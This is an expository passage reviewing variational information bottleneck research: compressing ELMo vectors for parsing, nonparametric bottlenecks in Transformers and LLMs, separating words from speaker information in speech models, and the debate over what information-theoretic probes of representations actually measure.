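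| Russian | 78.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | +1.4 |
| Spanish | 80.8 | 80.2 | 83.5 | 83.7 | +0.2 |

Li and Eisner's figures support a weaker claim than the one they make, which is that the VIB outperforms all three alternatives in eight of the nine languages and is not significantly worse in the ninth, Hindi. The VIB beats the uncompressed vectors in eight languages, though the difference in Italian is not significant. It is clearly ahead of the noise-free network in six languages, ties with it in Italian, leads by a non-significant 0.2 points in Spanish, and is 0.5 points behind in Hindi.

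The average score across the languages rises from 80.1 for the uncompressed vectors to 81.6 for the noise-free network and 82.6 for the VIB. About three-fifths of the improvement comes from learning a narrower representation for the task, and two-fifths from the noise and the penalty on information. PCA lowers the average to 79.1.

The gains from adding noise only loosely fit the earlier explanation that compression helps most when labelled data are scarce. Russian and Chinese, which had the least annotated text, gained 1.4 and 2.0 points over the noise-free network, and Spanish, which had the most, gained 0.2. But French, which had the second most, still gained 1.2.

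Parsing with the discrete tags is much less accurate, averaging 70.3, but their baseline is different. Li and Eisner gave the same kind of parser the correct part-of-speech labels instead of any vectors, and it averaged 69.2. The learned tags did better in six languages, most of all in Chinese (59.1 against 51.0), and worse in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian, significantly so in one of the three.

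Li and Eisner call this a comparison at the same level of granularity, because they chose β so that the learned tags were about as random, given the word's vector, as the part-of-speech labels. This does not equalise the total information. The 64 learned tags can carry up to 4.16 nats per word, while the labels, with at most 17 parts of speech, can carry at most 2.83. Some of the advantage may come from having more tags rather than from a better choice of categories.

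### ELMo's content and the parser's needs

By the data processing inequality, ELMo's layer 1 vectors for English contain at least the about 1.9 nats of part-of-speech information that the codes retained, and enough information about transitivity for a classifier to reach 0.87. These findings are modest, because most English words have one usual part of speech, so any vector that identifies the word contains nearly all of its part-of-speech information.

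Little of the part-of-speech information in the compressed codes depends on ELMo's use of context. When Li and Eisner compressed the layer 0 vectors, which ELMo computes from spelling alone, the codes retained 72% of the part-of-speech information on average, about the same as with layers 1 and 2. The encoder may have learned from the parsing data which words have similar grammatical roles, with ELMo supplying only a good description of each word's form.

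ELMo's processing of the sentence improved English parsing a good deal: the uncompressed vectors scored 74.5 with layer 0, 82.4 with layer 1 and 79.8 with layer 2. In each of the other eight languages, layers 0 and 1 scored within about half a point of each other. The parser has its own recurrent network and can assemble context from the separate words, which would make contextual vectors partly redundant. Compression narrowed the English gap between layers 0 and 1. The compressed layer 0 vectors reached 82.2, almost level with the uncompressed layer 1 vectors, while the compressed layer 1 vectors reached 85.1.

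Which information disappears at high β depends on the task and the decoder. ELMo encodes word stems, since the network could still identify more than 85% of them after light compression. Stronger compression removes them because they help the parser too little. The same reasoning applies to the distinction between proper and common nouns. ELMo's layer 0 reads a word letter by letter, including any capital, so the original vectors very likely encode the distinction, and it is missing from the code because it helps dependency parsing too little.

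Li and Eisner expect a bottleneck trained on sentiment labels to keep the sentiment and discard most of the syntax. A weaker parser that could not combine neighbouring words would presumably need more information in each code. The compressed code therefore contains the information in the vectors that a particular parser needs, under one annotation scheme and for a given amount of training data.

### A bottleneck inside the network

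Later work moved the bottleneck from a language model's output into its layers. The usual architecture is now the Transformer, which keeps one vector for each word or character and passes information between positions using attention, a weighted average over those vectors. An ordinary VIB can limit the information in each vector, but the number of vectors still grows with the length of the text. James Henderson and Fabio Fehr introduced the nonparametric variational information bottleneck (NVIB) in 2023 to limit both.

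For every vector, an NVIB layer computes the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, as a VIB does, and a pseudo-count that determines how much weight the vector receives. During training, the layer draws noisy vectors from the Gaussians and random weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. Attention then favours the vectors with large weights. One part of the penalty makes the individual vectors less informative, and another pushes the total pseudo-count down. The layer drops any vector whose pseudo-count reaches zero.

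Behjati, Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, built this bottleneck into the last three of a Transformer's six encoder layers, with a stronger penalty in each successive layer. They trained the model from scratch on Wikipedia text, one character at a time, to restore sentences with 10% of their characters missing. The training used no labels for words, parts of speech or parses, whereas Li and Eisner trained their bottleneck on complete syntactic trees.

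The top layer kept about 35% of its vectors, and its attention grouped the characters into blocks that often coincided with words. Behjati and colleagues matched the blocks to the real words and found an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 78.9%, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary Transformer. The ordinary model's blocks were usually one or two characters long, so they rarely crossed a word boundary but covered little of each word.

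To see what else the layers contained, Behjati and colleagues froze both models and trained probes on seven tasks from SentEval, a standard set of tests for sentence representations. Each probe averaged a layer's vectors and passed the result through a small network. The table shows accuracy for the top layer.

| What the probe predicts | Chance | Ordinary Transformer | With NVIB |
|---|---|---|---|
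| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50% | 54.7% | 60.8% |
| Whether two coordinated clauses have changed places | 50% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5% | 42.1% | 57.7% |
| Depth of the syntactic tree | 12.5% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Tense of the main verb | 50% | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Number of the subject | 50% | 76.8% | 80.4% |
| Number of the object | 50% | 77.6% | 82.1% |

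The bottleneck model did better on all seven tests, with its largest lead on identifying the sequence of phrases. On a further test, sorting short scientific texts into 20 subfields, its average F1 score was 48.0%, compared with 45.1%. Compressing characters into larger units seems to make grammatical structure, and to some extent topic, easier to recover from the model's representations.

The cause is less certain than the table suggests. The model with NVIB was also better on most tasks in its first three layers, which have no bottleneck. In the first layer, it scored 83.4% on tense, against 73.1% for the ordinary model. The bottlenecks in the upper layers could have changed what the lower ones learned. But Behjati and colleagues stopped training the two models when they were equally good at restoring text, which took 8,000 steps with NVIB and 2,500 without, so longer training may account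 for some of the difference.

The two experiments also support different conclusions. Li and Eisner compressed vectors from ELMo, which was already trained, so anything they found in the code had to come from those vectors or from what the encoder learned to do with them. Behjati and colleagues trained a new model around the bottleneck, so their probes show how compression changes what a network learns rather than what an existing language model contains.

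*Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) again applies the method to pretrained models. It rewrites a Transformer as an equivalent NVIB model, then gradually increases the uncertainty in its vectors without further training. This improved summaries of texts unlike the training data. Fehr (2025), in *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, extends the approach to fine-tuning models of speech, text, graphs and images. This work mainly aims to improve performance on unfamiliar data and does not examine which grammatical distinctions a compressed vector retains.

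### Few applications to large language models

Few researchers have repeated Li and Eisner's experiment on the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026. Bottlenecks on these models mostly serve engineering purposes. For instance, *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (El Zein and Henderson, 2026) proposes adding noise to text vectors so that people can share them without revealing the original text.

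The study closest in design is about books that language models have memorised. In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) inserted an NVIB layer between the frozen body of a language model and the frozen output layer that predicts the next word or word piece. They trained only the new layer, using two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Then they counted the overlapping passages of a book that a model would continue word for word with a probability of at least 0.1%.

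With NVIB, Llama's count for *Animal Farm* fell from 1,506 to 106. Adding an ordinary Transformer layer of similar size, without noise, reduced it to 502, so the extra layer by itself accounted for much of the drop. The count for *Crime and Punishment* fell less, from 1,432 to 1,219 with the ordinary layer and 957 with NVIB. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0% to 59.8% with NVIB, about the same as with the ordinary layer, and Qwen's barely changed.

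El Zein and colleagues aimed to preserve general linguistic knowledge while filtering out memorised sequences, but they measured that linguistic knowledge only indirectly, through tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Their results do not show whether the compressed vectors keep transitivity or merge proper and common nouns. The losses would probably differ from those in Li and Eisner's codes. Predicting the next word usually requires much information about meaning and particular words, so there is no general reason for a bottleneck trained on that task to discard word stems.

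Current research on syntax in large language models mainly uses tools other than the variational bottleneck. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used a linear method and found that syntax and meaning are partly separable. Meaning was clearest in the central layers, while syntax remained prominent across a wider range of layers. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) is closer to the bottleneck idea, but it measures information during a model's training without fitting a noisy encoder. It found that a model with 1 billion parameters held more information about individual words or word pieces, and less about their context, than larger models did. In Li and Eisner's codes, the word itself also accounted for far more of the information than its context, but the proportions are not comparable because a bottleneck trained for parsing had selected that information.

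## Separating words from sound in speech models

When the label of a speech recording is its transcript, the speaker's voice and mood and the sound of the microphone are mostly nuisances, which a bottleneck should drop. Mohebbi and colleagues (2024, revised October 2026) used one bottleneck to keep the words and a second to keep whatever else in the sound helps with a chosen task.

### Two bottlenecks in sequence

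Stage 1 trains a bottleneck on transcription, where the input and the label differ in length. A model such as wav2vec 2.0 produces about 50 vectors a second, while a person reading aloud covers roughly 15 characters in that time, and the transcripts don't mark which vectors belong to which character. For each code, the decoder therefore outputs a probability for every character and for a blank. A fixed rule turns a sequence of characters and blanks into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks, so "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat" if the hyphen stands for a blank. The loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that reduce to the correct text. Because the decoder is one linear layer applied to each code separately, each code must contain enough information to identify which character, if any, belongs at that moment.

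Stage 2 freezes the text encoder and trains a second encoder on the same hidden states, with emotion or speaker identity as the label. The decoder receives both codes. An attention layer weights the moments of the recording, and a classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average. If Z₁ is the text code and Z₂ the new one, the information they carry together about the label is

I(Z₁,Z₂;Y) = I(Z₁;Y) + I(Z₂;Y|Z₁).

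Training can't change the first term on the right, because Z₁ is frozen. Z₂ can therefore reduce the loss only by adding information that Z₁ lacks, while the penalty applies to everything Z₂ contains. If "terrible" in the text code already suggests anger, repeating the word in Z₂ raises the rate without improving the prediction.

Mohebbi and colleagues took their emotion data from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. They used 4,064 utterances, about five hours in all, divided equally among angry, happy, neutral and sad. Both wording and tone influence these labels. For speaker identity, they used 4,000 training clips and 1,000 test clips by 24 people from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. They applied the method to eight speech models: two sizes each of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, three versions of these fine-tuned for transcription, and the encoder of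 a small Whisper model.

### What probes can read from each code

To check the separation, Mohebbi and colleagues froze the codes and trained new probes on the Common Voice clips. They used a linear probe to recover the transcript and scored it by word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. They used other probes, each with an attention layer, to predict the clip's average loudness and pitch (each divided into four equal groups) and the speaker's gender and identity. The table gives the results for wav2vec 2.0 Base, including two codes trained without the information penalty.

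| What the probe reads | Speaker | Gender | Pitch | Loudness | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Text code | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Emotion code | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Speaker code | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Text code, no penalty | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Emotion code, no penalty | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1 |
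| Nothing (guessing) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Every speaker can be identified from the hidden state, but almost none from the text code. The text code also gives a better transcript than the hidden state it comes from. It can't contain more information about the words, so the encoder must have made that information easier for a linear probe to decode. But for the three fine-tuned models, whose hidden states already suit transcription, the text code was slightly worse than the hidden state (0.20 against 0.17 for wav2vec 2.0 Base, for example).

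The speaker code's 0.99 is the least surprising result, since the probe repeats the task the code was trained on. The results for loudness and pitch are more informative because neither was a label in stage 2. The code apparently keeps them because they help tell people apart. Common Voice volunteers use their own recording equipment, so the code may contain information about microphones as well as voices.

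The emotion code keeps only part of the speaker information. Across the eight models, a probe identified the speaker from this code with 17% to 52% accuracy. Picking the right person out of 24 in 40% of cases is far from anonymity, though Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that such codes could help protect privacy. Some overlap between emotion and speaker information is hard to avoid, because pitch and loudness express emotion and also differ between people.

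Mohebbi and colleagues also tested the encoders on recordings of 24 actors speaking the same two sentences with different emotions. Without retraining, the text codes clustered by sentence in a two-dimensional plot, and the acoustic codes clustered roughly by emotion. The text encoder needs training only once, so they reused it for 40 speakers from VoxCeleb, another collection of recordings, and trained only stage 2. With HuBERT, the new code identified the speaker with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for a linear decoder on the hidden state. With wav2vec 2.0, the accuracies were 0.58 and 0.57.

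### Removing the penalty, the sequence and the schedule

Without the information penalty, the speaker can be identified from the text code in 90% of cases. Training on transcripts makes a code represent words well but does not penalise it for keeping information about the voice. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from other systems, where several representations trained to emphasise linguistic content still kept about as much other sound information as the raw HuBERT vectors. The penalty removes most of the recoverable voice information but raises the word error rate from 0.34 to 0.48.

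For the emotion code, the penalty makes almost no difference. Speaker accuracy is 0.37 without it and 0.40 with it, and the word error rate is 1 either way. The argument that repeating the words raises the rate is valid, but this experiment doesn't show that the penalty on rate keeps them out. Perhaps an encoder trained on a few hours of emotion-labeled speech never learns to encode words, or perhaps the word error rate is too coarse to detect the words it does keep.

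Mohebbi and colleagues also trained both codes at once, which usually made transcription worse, often much worse. For wav2vec 2.0 Base, the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, rose from 0.45 to 1, so the text code became useless. For the fine-tuned version, it rose from 0.12 to 0.17 when the second code was trained on emotion and to 0.74 when it was trained on speaker identity. Transcription improved only for HuBERT Large trained with emotion, where the error rate fell from 0.37 to 0.35. Emotion accuracy fell for every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points. One likely reason is that the second code has to learn what to leave out while the first is still changing. The comparison measures only task performance, so it doesn't show whether joint training also mixes words and voice.

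With the compression weight β fixed at 0.1 or 0.3, the codes performed well but held some of the same information. Transcription was never better than guessing when β was fixed at 0.5 or more. Raising β steadily from 0.1 to 1 during training avoided both problems. Early in training, the decoder can't yet use the code, so keeping information in it brings no benefit to offset a strong penalty, and training fills the code with noise. A weak penalty lets the code become useful first, and the rising β then removes the information that contributes least.

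Under the exact objective, an empty code is optimal when β is 1 or higher, yet the code still holds information at a final β of 1. Either the two losses are on different scales, as would happen if the KL term were averaged over time steps and the transcription loss summed over the sentence, or training ends before the code empties.

### Which layers and which moments matter

To find where in a speech model words and sound are each available, Mohebbi and colleagues repeated both stages on one layer at a time. In HuBERT, transcription improved steadily through the layers. In wav2vec 2.0, it was best in the middle layers, and the decoder could recover no words from the last ones. Fine-tuning for transcription reversed this, sharply improving transcription from the last layers.

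They then predicted emotion separately from each layer's text code and acoustic code. After fine-tuning, the acoustic code in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 contributed much less, and the text code contributed more. An ordinary probe on the hidden state would show that emotion had become harder to predict from these layers, but it would not show that the remaining evidence had shifted from tone to wording. In HuBERT, the acoustic code contributed most in the middle layers and the text code in the last layers.

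Fine-tuning seems to discard information about sound only near the output, where it no longer helps. A probe using a weighted average of all layers of the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 Base still identified every speaker, presumably from information in the early layers. An emotion code made from the same average revealed less about the speaker than one from the original model, with a speaker identification accuracy of 0.17 instead of 0.40.

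The attention weights from stage 2 indicate which moments influence a prediction. Mohebbi and colleagues marked the peaks and valleys of loudness and pitch in each emotion recording, and the words that a standard tool rates as positive or negative. They then multiplied each moment's weight by its mark and summed the products. For comparison, they did the same with integrated gradients, a common method that traces a prediction back to its inputs, applied to the uncompressed hidden state.

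| Source of the weights | Loudness peaks and valleys | Pitch peaks and valleys | Positive or negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text code | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acoustic code | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The acoustic weights favour changes in loudness and pitch, and the text weights put three times as much on emotional words as either alternative. The text weights also overlap with loudness, which Mohebbi and colleagues attribute to speakers stressing emotional words. Scores can be compared safely only within a column, since they also depend on how many moments are marked. Because each vector in these models draws on the surrounding audio, a high weight on one moment doesn't prove that the evidence was in the sound at exactly that moment.

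### How much the failed probes rule out

An accuracy of 0.07 appears to be better than guessing. With 24 equally common speakers, a guesser would be right on about 42 of 1,000 clips, with a standard deviation of 6.3, so 70 correct answers is about 4.5 standard deviations higher. Guessing would produce even 65, the lowest count that rounds to 0.07, less than once in a thousand attempts. By this calculation, the text code contains some information about the speaker, though it could be as little as 0.012 of the 4.58 bits needed to identify one.

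But the calculation assumes that every speaker has the same number of clips, and other scores in the same results cast doubt on that. Three codes from a different system, FACodec, score 0.02, which is too far below 0.04 to be bad luck. A probe that has learned nothing and always predicts the same speaker scores that speaker's share of the clips, so unequal shares would explain both 0.02 and 0.07. Loudness accuracy also falls to 0.20 in one case where guessing should give 0.25. The score of 0.07 is therefore not firm evidence that speaker information leaks, nor is it evidence that the information has been removed. A better test would compare the score with the most frequent speaker's share of the clips.

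The text code probably leaks a little information about the speaker. It has one entry for each moment, so it records how long each sound lasts as well as which sound it is. *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification* (Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi, 2024) found that the durations of speech sounds alone reveal something about who is speaking, even after software has disguised the voice. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) describes a stricter case, in which software transcribed each recording and a synthetic voice read out the transcript. A recogniser that received only the sequence of speech sounds and their durations had an equal error rate of 34.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

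This kind of information can survive even when the voice's timbre is completely gone. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) therefore tests for timbre by predicting pitch and the balance of frequencies, rather than by standard speaker recognition. Pitch is also an imperfect test, because the words partly determine the melody of a sentence. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* concludes that any code that keeps the words will retain some correlation with pitch.

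The word error rate of 1 for the acoustic codes is even weaker evidence. A word counts as correct only if all its letters are. If a probe got each letter right 30% of the time, independently, it would spell about one five-letter word in 400 correctly, and the error rate would round to 1. A CTC probe that has only faint evidence may also assign the blank a higher probability than any letter at every time step. It would then output an empty transcript, which has an error rate of exactly 1 whatever the code contains. Counting errors by character wouldn't help, because an empty transcript's character error rate is also 1.

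So an acoustic code could distinguish vowels from consonants, or mark where words begin, without lowering the word error rate. A more sensitive test would be to predict the speech sound at each moment from the code and measure the cross-entropy. The recordings of the 24 actors allow an even simpler test, because a classifier would only have to identify which of two sentences was spoken. The plot suggests that the acoustic codes don't separate the sentences, but a classifier could find a difference that isn't visible in the plot.

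### SpeechSplit and FACodec

Mohebbi and colleagues ran the same probes on two earlier systems that separate the components of speech by learning to reconstruct the audio. *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced SpeechSplit, which has separate encoders for content, rhythm and pitch. The decoder also receives a label for the speaker's identity. The system randomly stretches and squeezes the input to the content and pitch encoders in time, so only the rhythm encoder receives the full timing. If each code is just large enough for its own component, each encoder must encode only that component for the decoder to reconstruct the audio. Stage 2 of Mohebbi and colleagues' method relies on the same principle, that a tight bottleneck passes on what the decoder cannot get elsewhere.

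SpeechSplit limits information through the size of its codes rather than an adjustable penalty, so the sizes need careful tuning. When Qian and colleagues made the rhythm code too large, swapping in the rhythm code of another recording also changed the pitch and the voice, a sign that everything had passed through the rhythm code. They also proved that the separation is exact, but only if the parts of speech are statistically independent and each code has exactly the right capacity.

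FACodec, from *NaturalSpeech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024), represents each 12.5 milliseconds of audio with separate tokens for prosody, content and fine detail, and the timbre of the whole recording with a single vector. Each token is chosen from a fixed list after the encoder reduces its output to eight dimensions. Training uses labels for the speech sounds to help FACodec learn the content tokens, and gradient reversal to discourage each part from carrying information meant for another.

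Both systems did poorly on Mohebbi and colleagues' probes. The content codes gave a word error rate of 1, and speaker identification accuracy was at most 0.05 for each of the two systems' seven parts. SpeechSplit's content code predicted average pitch better than its pitch code did (0.30 against 0.21), which Mohebbi and colleagues interpret as contamination.

The comparison is unfair to both SpeechSplit and FACodec. The VIB's text encoder learned to work with a linear decoder that spells out characters, and the transcription probe is the same kind of decoder. SpeechSplit produces one code every 128 milliseconds, or about eight a second. A CTC probe can output at most one character per code, so it can't transcribe speech at 15 characters a second even if the codes contain every word. Repeating each code wouldn't help, because a linear probe gives the same output for identical codes. FACodec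 produces enough codes, but they describe sounds instead of letters, and the same sound is spelled differently in "fish", "phone" and "enough". A linear probe that processes one moment at a time can't use the neighbouring sounds to choose the right spelling.

The claim of contamination is flawed in a similar way. SpeechSplit shifts every speaker's pitch to a common average before the pitch encoder receives it, so the pitch code should predict average pitch poorly, and its score of 0.21 isn't a failure. The content code's score of 0.30 may still reflect a small leak.

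Linear probes had found no speaker information in FACodec's content, prosody or detail tokens, but Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Kanade*, found plenty with a stronger probe. They trained a speaker recognition network on the tokens and identified speakers with 76.8% accuracy among the many in a collection of celebrity recordings. The test excluded only the timbre vector, so the score probably reflects prosody and detail as well as content. A Transformer trained to transcribe all the tokens together had a word error rate of just 8.2%.

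FACodec's separation is worse than its probe scores suggest, because most of the speaker information is in the tokens rather than in the timbre vector. Mohebbi and colleagues were right that nobody had properly checked the systems built for reconstruction. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) explains that listening to the rebuilt audio isn't enough, because a decoder can learn to ignore information that sits redundantly in the wrong part of the representation. But the published probes of the VIB's text code are as simple as the ones that missed the speaker in FACodec's tokens, so they could also have missed speaker information in that code.

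A tight bottleneck can pass the harder test. Huang, McIntosh and colleagues' system, Kanade, gives its decoder one vector for the whole recording and limits the content tokens to 171 or 341 bits a second. The speaker recognition network identified only 0.2% to 0.3% of speakers from those tokens. Its equal error rate in deciding whether two recordings came from the same person was 44.1% at 171 bits a second and 36.2% at 341, compared with 50% for guessing. The tokens therefore still carry some speaker information, and they carry more when the bottleneck is wider.

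### Noise in speech recognition with a language model

A bottleneck can also make speech recognition more reliable. In *VIB-AVSR*, Arora, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a recogniser in which Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, receives vectors from Whisper and a lip-reading model. They placed VIBs after the language model's fourth and eighth layers and applied them only to the audio vectors, since background noise doesn't affect the video or the text. They trained the bottlenecks together with small adapters inside the language model, so that the model could adjust to the bottlenecks.

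The test used clips from BBC programmes mixed with either babble (many voices at once) or other speech. The table gives word error rates in per cent, averaged over the three levels at which the interference was louder than the speaker.

| Training audio | Interference | Without VIB | With VIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| With noise | Babble | 26.84 | 24.59 |
| With noise | Speech | 17.24 | 16.55 |
| With noise | None | 2.72 | 2.38 |
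| Clean | Babble | 33.85 | 30.64 |
| Clean | Speech | 23.78 | 21.83 |
| Clean | None | 2.34 | 2.42 |

The bottleneck helped most under heavy noise, even when training had included none. The smaller differences may not be meaningful, because the main results and the ablations differ by 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points at two babble levels for what appears to be the same configuration.

These gains don't show that the bottleneck removed the noise. After each bottleneck, Arora and colleagues pass on the average of the code and the original vector, so later layers still receive the uncompressed vector at half weight, and the KL term doesn't limit what reaches them. When they passed on the code alone, the error rate was 4.58% without interference and 31.13% at the middle of the three babble levels, compared with 2.72% and 27.55% with no bottleneck.

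A single bottleneck between Whisper and the language model worked without such a bypass, with error rates of 2.37% and 25.27% under the same two conditions, nearly as good as the chosen design. But its β was one ten-millionth, so training barely penalized extra information, and the improvement may come more from the random noise added to the vectors during training than from compression.

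## Present, readable or used: what it means for a model to encode something

The bottleneck codes for parsing and speech kept parts of speech, transitivity, pitch and speaker identity. Saying that ELMo or HuBERT "encodes" these properties can mean that the information is present in the hidden state, that a particular reader can extract it, or that the model uses it to produce its output. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the next.

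Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for the number of the subject (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) and another for the number of the verb. In a test set where all four combinations are equally common, the verb agrees with its subject in half the sentences. The two coordinates determine agreement, so the full bit of information about it is present. But a linear classifier that outputs probabilities cannot extract any of it. Each coordinate averages zero both among the sentences that agree and among those that don't, so the classifier can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to every sentence. A small network that can multiply the two coordinates can extract the whole bit.

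Suppose a later layer adds a third coordinate, which is +1 for agreement and −1 otherwise. The linear classifier can read this perfectly. But if every weight leading out of the third coordinate is zero, overwriting it changes no output. Agreement is then readable there, but the model does not use that coordinate. Conversely, a model may multiply the first two coordinates and use the result even though a linear probe on them cannot detect agreement.

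### The argument that BERT knows nothing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the question of what is present has a trivial answer. Their argument, in the notation used here, is as follows.

1. To ask how much a representation encodes about a property Y is to ask for the mutual information I(H;Y).
2. The model computes H from the sentence X and nothing else, so by the data processing inequality I(H;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).
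3. No two sentences get the same vectors. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so a coincidence is vanishingly unlikely.
4. Some function therefore recovers the sentence from its vectors. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(H;Y).
5. The two quantities are equal.

BERT gives different sentences different vectors, so we know without running an experiment that the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights if it also gives different sentences different vectors. A perfect probe would measure how far sentences determine their parts of speech, which is a property of language rather than of BERT.

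The argument also reverses the usual advice to keep probes simple. Like the decoder's cross-entropy in a VIB, a probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on I(H;Y), so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues do not distinguish between a probe that finds syntax in the vectors and one that learns the task itself.

They acknowledge that the third premise ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer, but this is a weak objection. Even at 16 bits per coordinate, a vector of 768 numbers can distinguish every sentence in any corpus. The first premise is more open to dispute, and their own experiments give a reason to doubt it. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which the best probe left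 0.23 bits unexplained on BERT and 0.39 on fastText. In Turkish, the order was reversed, with 0.36 bits left unexplained on BERT and 0.23 on fastText.

If premise 3 holds, BERT's vector identifies the word, so it must contain at least as much information as a fixed vector for that word. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimates are lower for BERT than for the fixed vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set, and they call for a formal account of how easily a reader can extract information. The replies to their argument provide several such accounts.

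### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to tell how much of the work a probe does itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "play" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same probe on these tags. No linguistic regularity connects a word to its random tag, so the probe has to memorise the pairs. They then computed

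selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe identified the real part of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tag with 71.2%, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but had a much greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to constrain a probe, hardly raised selectivity.

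Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so probes should not be penalised for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other tests had pointed to the opposite. The random tag depends only on the word, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the tag. A high control score can therefore reflect how easily a probe can identify words from the vectors, as well as how much it can memorise.

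Selectivity is still widely used. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This is too strong if "encodes" means that the property is present, since the random tags are present as well. High selectivity is evidence that the real labels are easier to read than arbitrary ones.

The control also has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state recovers a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position removes this advantage from the comparison. The real probes still beat the shuffled ones by an average of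 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

### The length of a description

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the length of a message. A sender knows the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The sender transmits a probe and then whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. If θ stands for the probe's weights, q(θ) for a learned distribution over them and r(θ) for a fixed reference distribution, the message has a length of

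L = KL(q(θ)‖r(θ)) + E[−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ,θ)] bits.

This resembles the VIB loss, but the KL term applies to the probe's weights instead of the code for each input. A second version avoids sending weights. The sender transmits the labels in growing portions, and both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far before encoding the next portion. The message is short if the probe can learn the property from a few examples.

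On ELMo's layer 0, a probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. But the message for the random tags was longer, at 267 kilobits against 163 for the real tags, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. The method also distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one. For dependency labels, a probe reached 94.0% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 90.3% on a version with random weights above layer 0. The second kind of message took 74 kilobits for the trained model and 106 for the random one. By the argument from invertibility, both models contain the same information about the labels, but that information is easier to learn from the trained model.

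### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. They fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest cross-entropy that any member f of the family can reach:

H_V(Y|H) = inf E[−log₂ f(y|h)], over all f in V.

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

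I_V(H→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|H).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality fails. An encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted text, but a language-processing program can use only the decrypted text. In the agreement example, linear classifiers can use 0 bits from the first two coordinates and 1 bit when the third is added, although the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. A trained language model can therefore make information about syntax more usable without adding any.

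Usable information is also easier to estimate from data. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, as long as the family is not too complex. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the measure to make different comparisons on a single scale in bits.

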